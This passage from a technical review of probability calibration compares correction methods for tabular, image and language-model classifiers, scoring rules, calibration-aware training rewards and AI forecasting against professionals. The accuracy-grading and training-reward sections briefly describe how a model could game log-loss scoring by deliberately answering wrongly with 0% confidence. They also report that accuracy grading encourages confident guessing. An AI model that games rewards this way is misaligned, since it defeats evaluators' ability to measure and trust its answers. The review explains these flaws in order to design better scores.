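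How much correction helped depended on the classifiers. On TabRepo, the best win rate was around 0.6 and the uncorrected classifiers had about 0.5, so no method improved on them consistently. On TabArena, quadratic scaling, spline and beta calibration had win rates above 0.7, while the uncorrected models were below 0.5. On the image classifiers, the best correction exceeded 0.8 and the uncorrected models fell below 0.2, but this result comes from only 13 experiments on three datasets.

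In the two-class TabArena experiments, Platt scaling improved the Brier score by 0.0025 on average when applied to log-odds, but by only 0.0005 when applied to raw probabilities. On TabRepo, Platt scaling on raw probabilities had a lower win rate than no correction.

#### Isotonic regression under two scores

The next table shows how much isotonic regression and Platt scaling on the log-odds improved on the uncorrected classifiers, on average. Positive numbers mean an improvement. With more than two classes, both methods fit one curve per class and then normalise the results.

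| Benchmark | Experiments | Isotonic: Brier score | Isotonic: log loss | Platt: Brier score | Platt: log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabRepo, two classes | 832 | +0.0023 | −0.162 | +0.0030 | +0.011 |
| TabArena, two classes | 314 | +0.0015 | −0.029 | +0.0025 | +0.014 |
| Images, two classes | 13 | +0.030 | −0.234 | +0.034 | +1.024 |
| TabRepo, more classes | 520 | +0.0045 | −0.139 | +0.0050 | +0.014 |
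| TabArena, more classes | 84 | −0.0006 | −0.277 | 0.0000 | −0.007 |
| Images, more classes | 20 | +0.042 | −0.122 | +0.045 | +0.544 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 8 | −0.015 | −4.616 | +0.001 | +0.009 |

Isotonic regression improved the Brier score on five of the seven benchmarks but worsened log loss on all seven. Many of these averages are uncertain because the datasets differ widely. For two-class TabRepo, the 95% interval for the change in log loss runs from about −0.33 to zero, where negative values mean worse. The worsening on ImageNet and on TabArena with more than two classes is well beyond what chance would produce.

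A comparison with Venn–Abers shows that isotonic regression's zeros worsen its log loss. Venn–Abers uses the same kind of fit but cannot report 0 or 1 in two-class problems. On the two-class image classifiers, it improved log loss by 1.15, while isotonic regression worsened it by 0.23. Both improved the Brier score by similar amounts, 0.035 for Venn–Abers and 0.030 for isotonic regression.

#### Why smooth curves beat bins

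Corrections based on bins give all the reported probabilities in a bin the same corrected value, which they estimate from the cases in that bin alone. A smooth curve uses all the calibration cases to estimate each corrected value, and it gives different reported probabilities different corrected values.

Centred isotonic regression joins the isotonic groups with straight lines, which allows a direct test of smoothing. On two-class TabRepo, it improved the Brier score by 0.0030, compared with 0.0023 for ordinary isotonic regression, and it also did better on two-class TabArena. On the image classifiers, its average gain was smaller than the ordinary version's. It also keeps the ordinary version's probabilities of exactly zero, so its log loss was just as poor.

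Binning does harm that ECE does not measure. Among 20 methods compared on TabRepo's two-class problems, histogram binning with equal numbers of predictions in each bin had the best ECE but the worst Brier score, and it lowered accuracy by 0.57 percentage points.

On ImageNet, the same method improved ECE by 0.028 but lowered accuracy by 74 percentage points. Each of the thousand classes occurs in about 0.1% of images. With ten equally full bins per class, the top bin holds 10% of the images, so even if it contains every image of the class, the class's frequency there is only about 1%. The average image falls in the top bin of about 100 classes. The classifier may have given one of those classes a probability of 0.9 and the others almost nothing, but binning gives them all similar probabilities, so the highest one often belongs to the wrong class.

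#### Three or more classes

With more than two classes, structured matrix scaling had the best average win rate. Structured vector scaling, a simpler version without the off-diagonal entries, came second, and ordinary vector scaling came third. Berta and colleagues ran the comparison and designed the winning method themselves, but their code and predictions are public, so others can check the ranking.

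The 20 experiments with image classifiers show the effect of penalties most clearly.

| Correction | Numbers to fit for K classes | Improvement in Brier score | Improvement in log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured matrix scaling | K(K + 1) | +0.052 | +0.577 |
| Structured vector scaling | 2K | +0.048 | +0.565 |
| Vector scaling | 2K | +0.048 | +0.492 |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | +0.041 | +0.537 |
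| Dirichlet calibration | K(K + 1) | +0.001 | +0.210 |
| Matrix scaling | K(K + 1) | −0.101 | −7.628 |

The three matrix methods differ mainly in their penalties, and Dirichlet calibration again ran without tuning.

Fitting a separate correction for each class works well when there are few classes. On TabRepo datasets with three classes, one-versus-rest spline calibration beat structured matrix scaling more often than not, but this was no longer true once the comparison included datasets with four to six classes. One-versus-rest Platt scaling on the log-odds ranked fifth overall and ran about a hundred times faster than the spline.

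Ensemble temperature scaling, which mixes the temperature-scaled probabilities with the original ones and a uniform distribution, gave the best Brier score on ImageNet. But it improved log loss by only 0.026, compared with 0.041 for structured vector scaling and 0.040 for plain temperature scaling.

Berta and colleagues also tried correcting probabilities with general-purpose learners such as CatBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Even with safeguards against overfitting, these usually performed worse than purpose-built methods. CatBoost did better on two-class TabRepo when its trees were shallower and when the corrected probability was not allowed to fall as the original one rose. Isotonic regression also imposes this second constraint.

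### Strong classifiers gain least

*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) covers 21 classifiers, from naive Bayes to recent neural networks trained in advance on many tables, on the 30 two-class tasks in TabArena. Manokhin and Grønhaug ran the classifiers without tuning. They split each dataset into five parts, tested on each in turn, and took the calibration cases from the other four.

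| Correction | Average change in log loss | Share of runs with lower log loss | Average change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venn–Abers | −14.17% | 63.2% | −4.14% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67.1% | −3.91% |
| Platt scaling | −9.75% | 49.8% | |
| Isotonic regression | slightly higher | | −3.74% |

Platt scaling lowered log loss in only about half of the runs, yet its average gain was almost 10%. The average must come from a minority of runs with very large gains, so it is a poor guide to what a developer should expect from a typical classifier. Linear discriminant analysis, a simple method that separates classes with a straight boundary, generally improved with correction, while CatBoost generally got worse.

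The same held for other strong models. TabICL, a pre-trained network with the best log loss in the study, ranked ahead of all its corrected versions. CatBoost and the explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate curves for the features, also ranked ahead of all their corrected versions. TabPFN, another pre-trained network, was an exception and ranked higher with beta calibration than without.

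A strong classifier may score worse after correction because some of its training cases went to the calibration set, not because the correction harmed its probabilities. Manokhin and Grønhaug point out that their design cannot separate the two effects. A developer could separate them by also testing an uncorrected copy trained on the smaller set. CalArena compares the same classifier before and after correction, so its results isolate the effect of the correction but leave out the effect of setting cases aside.

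The two studies also differ on Platt scaling, which did well in CalArena when applied to the log-odds. Manokhin and Grønhaug got weaker results with it, and describe it as a sigmoid applied to a classifier's raw score. If that score was a probability, their result is consistent with CalArena, where Platt scaling did worse on raw probabilities. The classifiers differed too, since CalArena's TabArena experiments include only tuned models near the top of the leaderboard.

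Accuracy barely changed, with a largest average gain of 0.008%. Beta calibration was the only method to raise average AUC-ROC, by 0.062%. Corrections roughly doubled peak memory use in training, and Venn–Abers raised the processor time for predictions by 140% on average. Manokhin and Grønhaug ran no significance tests, so the half-point gap between Venn–Abers and beta calibration is not evidence that either is better. They recommend starting with either method and suggest that working on a better classifier may sometimes help more.

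### Should a developer correct a random forest?

Shaker and Hüllermeier found no correction that consistently improved on a forest with well-chosen settings. The accuracies they list indicate that they applied most corrections to the tuned forest, which makes the comparison direct. These are averages over the 30 datasets:

| Tuned forest with | Brier score (one error counted) | Log loss | ECE (20 bins) |
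|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.088 | 0.302 | 0.077 |
| Platt scaling | 0.090 | 0.292 | 0.094 |
| Boström's formula | 0.089 | 0.309 | 0.078 |
| Beta calibration | 0.093 | 0.424 | 0.092 |
| Venn–Abers | 0.095 | 0.309 | 0.064 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.096 | 1.022 | 0.080 |

The best correction depends on the score. Platt scaling lowered log loss on 15 of the 30 datasets but the Brier score on only 4. This is probably because Platt scaling on the raw probability removes the forest's exact zeros but slightly distorts its other probabilities. On the SPF dataset, where the tuned forest was already nearly perfect, Platt scaling raised the log loss from 0.00001 to 0.010.

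The small size of many of the datasets favoured the uncorrected forest. Sixteen of the 30 have fewer than 1,000 cases, so their calibration sets had fewer than 80. Only two calibration sets had at least 1,000 cases, the size from which isotonic regression had matched Platt scaling in 2005. The findings are therefore good evidence about small tabular problems but weak evidence about large ones. Two of the datasets have identical sizes and results, so they are probably the same data under different names.

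Sinaga and Nair (2025) reported a much larger effect. Their forest's ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.045 with Platt scaling and to 0.034 with isotonic regression, reductions of 74% and 80%.

The two results are compatible. A forest whose reports are off by 17 percentage points on average has a lot to correct, while the average ECE in Shaker and Hüllermeier's study was less than half as large before any correction. Many of their test sets also had fewer than four cases per bin, so much of that smaller figure must have been noise, which no correction can remove. In their largest dataset, 14,980 brain recordings on which tuning had gone wrong, Platt scaling cut the tuned forest's ECE by 86%, from 0.035 to 0.005, and lowered its log loss from 0.586 to 0.530.

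The brain recordings also show that any correction has limits. After Platt scaling, the tuned forest was still right on only 73% of cases, while an uncorrected default forest was right on 93% and had a log loss of 0.254.

### When the data later shift

A correction describes how a classifier's reports related to outcomes in the calibration set, so it may no longer apply if the population changes. The benchmarks above offer little guidance on such changes, because the TabArena tasks exclude data that change over time, and Manokhin and Grønhaug deliberately excluded them.

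Suppose first that a disease becomes more common but sick and healthy patients look the same as before. As in the formula for undersampling, the odds of every calibrated report then change by the same factor:

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

where π is the old frequency of the disease and π′ the new one. If 2% of patients in a family practice have cancer and 6% of those in a specialist clinic do, the factor is 3.13. A report of 1.5%, which is below the 3% threshold for urgent tests, should become 4.5%, which is above it. Only the constant c in Platt scaling on the log-odds needs to change, and the developer can calculate it from the new frequency without any new labelled cases.

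If the mix of patients changes while each kind of patient keeps the same risk, the effect on calibration depends on the grouping loss. In the earlier example, a classifier gives the same report to two kinds of case, with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. When the two kinds are equally common, the corrected report is 0.75. If the second kind later makes up 80% of cases, the event happens only 66% of the time, and the report of 0.75 is too high. A classifier with no grouping loss would stay calibrated, because all cases with the same report would have the same risk in any mix. Telling cases apart more finely therefore protects against this kind of change, while better calibration in the original population does not.

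The image classifiers that Hekler and colleagues tested are a practical example of a shift in data. For the newer, underconfident models, a temperature fitted on ImageNet would sharpen the probabilities enough to close the gap between confidence and accuracy there. The gap was smaller on ImageNet-V2, so the same temperature would probably make those models overconfident on it. For the older, overconfident models, a temperature fitted on ImageNet would probably correct too little on ImageNet-V2.

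If the relation between features and outcomes itself changes, for instance because a new treatment alters who falls ill, no formula can recover the right probabilities from the old data, so the developer needs recent labelled cases. These are usually scarce at first, which favours corrections with few numbers to fit. With 200 new cases, refitting a temperature adds about 0.0025 to the expected log loss and refitting the two numbers in Platt scaling adds about 0.005, while isotonic regression could add up to 0.36 just from predicting probabilities of zero.

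## How do language models fare when scored on their confidence?

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. When the text is a question with a fixed list of answers, the model acts as a classifier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* lists everyday cases, such as deciding whether an email is spam, which of five tools a program should call, or how urgent a support request is on a scale from 1 to 5.

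An evaluator can measure a model's confidence from the probabilities of the answer tokens. Suppose that after the words "The answer is", a model gives A 0.45, B 0.27, C 0.09, D 0.09 and all other tokens together 0.10. Dividing the first four by their sum gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1), and if B is correct, the log loss is 1.204. The evaluator can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which works for free-text answers too. Token probabilities are harder to use there because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. The stated percentage is the probability of a single event, that the answer is right, so evaluators score it like a two-class report.

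A language model's stated confidence and the probability it assigns to its answer tokens can both be badly overconfident. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They rewarded it only for correct answers, and it got 63.0% right. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37 and a Brier score of 0.37, the same as if it had claimed 100% every time. The average probability of its answer tokens had an ECE of 0.36, hardly better, because the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning and then assigns the words of that answer probabilities near 1.

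A right answer had a higher token probability than a wrong one 72% of the time, while the stated percentages did no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Platt scaling could therefore make the token probabilities useful, but no correction can separate answers that all have the same stated confidence.

### Why accuracy grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that grading tests by accuracy encourages models to produce plausible falsehoods. When they asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday, "if you know", it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing scores 0.003 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. However unsure a model is, some answer has a better expected score than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks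 they examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit.

They propose that each question state a confidence target t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p > t. At a target of 75%, a mistake costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3.) A guess with a 20% chance of being right expects 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points.

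| Chance that the answer is right | Accuracy grading | Target 50% (mistake costs 1) | Target 75% (costs 3) | Target 90% (costs 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Any, but the model says "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This score is the net benefit that medical researchers use to judge tests, except that the decision is whether to answer instead of whether to treat. It covers one threshold at a time. At a target of 75%, a model with 76% confidence and one with 99% confidence should both answer, and the score doesn't measure whether either percentage is accurate. Log loss covers all thresholds. If a model has a 20% chance of being right, stating 20% gives an expected log loss of 0.50, and stating 99% gives 3.69. Log loss needs no "I don't know" option,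 because a model can state a low percentage instead.

A model can game log loss on stated confidence by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence in it, which gives a perfect loss of 0. This doesn't work if the model must assign probabilities to a fixed list of answers, because the loss then depends on the probability it assigns to the true answer.

One objection to Kalai and colleagues' argument is that a survey of grading rules shows what the tests reward, but not how much of the models' behaviour the rules explain. Damani and colleagues' experiment gives the argument some direct support. Training a small model with rewards only for correct answers left its accuracy on six other sets of questions almost unchanged (53.3% before, 53.9% after), but raised its ECE from 0.40 to 0.46. However, the experiment tested training rewards in only one model, and a change in published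 benchmarks would affect training only indirectly.

Kalai and colleagues concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. A small slip is penalized as heavily as a dangerous falsehood, and a model can also express doubt by leaving out a detail or asking a question. The confidence target is somewhat arbitrary too, since the ideal penalty would reflect how much a mistake harms a particular user. They propose stating the target in the instructions, because a single model can then do best at every target by adjusting when it answers. If the penalty is hidden, whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher depends on the penalty chosen.

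### Calibration error beside accuracy

In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of very hard academic questions, models give an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The paper reports accuracy and root-mean-square calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across bins. This measure gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. In the first results, every model tested had low accuracy and high calibration error.

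Some of that error came from the questions. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked the benchmark, revised faulty items and tested leading models of early 2026 on both versions, with five attempts per question. These are the results for Google's Gemini 3 Pro:

| Questions | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set, original | 40.4% | 56 | 96 |
| Full set, revised | 48.2% | 49 | 97 |
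| Revised items only, original wording | 19.0% | 74 | 93 |
| Revised items only, new wording | 48.9% | 45 | 94 |

The last column gives an upper limit on the model's average confidence, because the average gap between confidence and accuracy can't exceed the calibration error. The limit barely changes while accuracy on the revised items rises by 30 points, as expected from a model that states roughly 95% confidence on every question. A model that always stated exactly 95% and was right 40.4% of the time would have a log loss of 1.81, far worse than the 0.69 for always stating 50%.

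Other models and tasks give better results. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) tested two frontier language models and Jev, a specialised model that returns probabilities for typed decisions, against human labels. Each of the 2,465 test cases paired a police crash report with a variable to read from it. One of the frontier models had a calibration error of 0.0027 and a calibration slope of 0.98, close to the ideal of 1. The other two models had errors of 0.023 and 0.028, and both overstated how common the events were. These figures don't contradict the ones above, because reading a fact from a report is much easier than an expert exam. But calibration has to be measured separately for each model, since the errors differed about tenfold on the same task.

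### Proper scores as training rewards

The usual reward for training a model to reason is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues added a proper score, the Brier score of the stated confidence q:

reward = correct − (q − correct)², where "correct" is 1 or 0

If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is q = p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. Log loss doesn't work as a replacement for the squared-error penalty in this reward.

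| Chance that the answer is right | Expected reward, correctness minus Brier score | Expected reward, correctness minus log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.27 |
| 60% | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a model is rewarded for correctness and penalized by log loss, and its best answer has probability p of being right. If p is below about 65%, the model would score higher by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in it. A larger reward for correctness narrows this range but can't remove it, because expected log loss rises infinitely steeply at p = 0. The Brier score avoids the problem as long as its weight is no greater than that of correctness.

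The table shows how the rewards affected the Qwen model. The separate confidence model in the third row is a second network of the same size, trained with log loss to predict whether the first network's answers are right.

| Training | Accuracy, trained task | ECE, trained task | Accuracy, six other tasks | ECE, six other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
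| Correctness only, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term lowered accuracy on the trained task by 0.9 points and nearly eliminated the calibration error there. It halved the error on unfamiliar tasks, but the error remained large. On mathematics problems, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.26 to 0.10. A variant first trained on 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty was the best calibrated on mathematics, but its accuracy in other subjects dropped significantly.

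Later work adopts the same idea. *RL-ARC* (2026) also subtracts a Brier score from correctness, and uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning as well as the figure it gives at the end. *SanSi* (2026) trains a decision model that picks an option at random according to its own probabilities and receives 1 or 0 for the result, minus the probability p_a it had given that option. Training shifts the probabilities in proportion to this reward, and the average shift is

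Σ p_a × (d_a − p_a) × ∇ ln p_a = Σ (d_a − p_a) × ∇p_a

where d_a is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, and ∇ means the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. The right-hand side is the direction that lowers half the Brier score, so a reward based on one sampled answer trains the whole probability vector. In three runs, accuracy averaged 71.7%, against 72.0% for ordinary supervised training, and ECE averaged 0.076 against 0.093. With so few runs, the accuracy gap could easily be chance, although ECE was lower in all three.

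If developers know the right answer to every training question, they can minimise a proper score directly. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) does this and points out that this method reaches the same optimum without the noise of random sampling. Developers need rewards when they can see the result of only the chosen action, as when a message goes to one department and nobody learns whether another would have handled it.

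Some recent rewards for calibration are not proper scores, so they don't guarantee that a model earns the most by reporting its confidence honestly. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) identifies two. One is based on the absolute gap between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, and the other on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

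### Sharpening forecasts that hedge

On forecasting questions, language models can show the opposite fault and hedge towards 50%. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several copies of a language model search the news, estimate the probability of an event and pass their estimates to a supervisor. The researchers found that the models hedged, and suspect that training on human feedback is the cause. In one example, a model was asked whether a swimming record would survive another month. It put the weekly chance of a new record at about 0.13%, then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to be safe. Their other example is weaker evidence of hedging, because the model gave a bond index a 60% chance of rising over a month, close to the historical rate of about 61%. That forecast may have been right even though the index did rise.

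Their remedy is Platt scaling on the log-odds with a fixed slope of √3 (about 1.73) and no constant, which turns 60% into 67% and 97% into 99.8%. They tested it against fitted corrections on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark.

| Correction | Brier score, fixed slope | Fitted on the other questions in the benchmark | Fitted on a different benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
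| None | 0.1140 | | |
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |

Isotonic regression did worse than Platt scaling, as it usually does with fewer than 1,000 cases. Both methods did worse when the calibration cases came from elsewhere, and in that situation a slope taken from earlier research beat a fitted one.

The correction also changed the comparison with people. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, scored 0.1110 on the same questions. This was better than the AI system's uncorrected score of 0.1140 and worse than its corrected score of 0.1076, though the difference from the corrected score is within chance. Alur and colleagues therefore sharpened the superforecasters' forecasts as well, and the AI system stayed ahead. The best slope for the superforecasters was 1.72, almost the same as √3. Both sets of forecasts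 were combined: the system's 0.1140 came from an average of ten runs, and the superforecasters' score came from a median of about eight people. The similar slopes suggest that some of the hedging comes from combining forecasts, since averaging calibrated forecasts makes them underconfident.

A fixed slope doesn't suit every system. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the same √3 to the average forecasts of another group of models, which worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542 and made the forecasts contradict each other more. For example, if a model gives an event 60% and its opposite 50%, the two add up to 110% before sharpening and 117% after.

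*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that the same model was overconfident on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a collection of economic data. Its correction fits one slope for all sources and a separate constant for each, with a penalty that keeps the constants small. The constants can correct forecasts that run too high or too low, but a source whose forecasts are too extreme would need its own slope. The evaluation may also make the correction look better than it is, because the calibration data could still include forecasts made for the same question on other dates.

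In July 2026, after the AIA report, ForecastBench's operators concluded that AI models had likely matched superforecasters on the benchmark.

### Bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus, the forecasting site that uses the logarithmic score, also compares AI bots with a team of ten professionals. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines a peer score as 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score, ln p for the outcome that happened, and everyone else's. With two teams, this is simply

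100 × (ln p_bots − ln p_pros)

If the bots gave the actual outcome 70% and the professionals gave it 80%, the bots score −13.4. Metaculus limits yes/no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so no question can produce an infinite loss. The comparison uses the forecasts that stand at one set time, and each team's forecast on a yes/no question is the median of its members' forecasts.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average scores for the top-ten bot team. The last column converts them into the geometric mean of a ratio, the probability the bots gave the outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave it.

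| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability relative to the professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 98.8% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

The conversion is approximate because some questions ask for a number and use probability densities. Metaculus lists 408 as the highest possible peer score on these questions. That is half of what its limits on densities would otherwise allow, so Metaculus appears to halve the differences in log score.

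The summer gap of 0.26 amounts to about 0.003 of log loss per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93.5% of the time. The result is a statistical tie, although it doesn't prove the teams are equal. In spring, with 99 questions, the 95% interval for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37.

The spring result also shows why the size of each win matters. Metaculus reports that the professionals beat the bots on 64% of the questions. Many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, though, so the average scores were close.

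The tie involved the best bots combined. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and four of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot, down from nine professionals in spring. These scores combine calibration with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, so the table can't show which of the two the bots improved.
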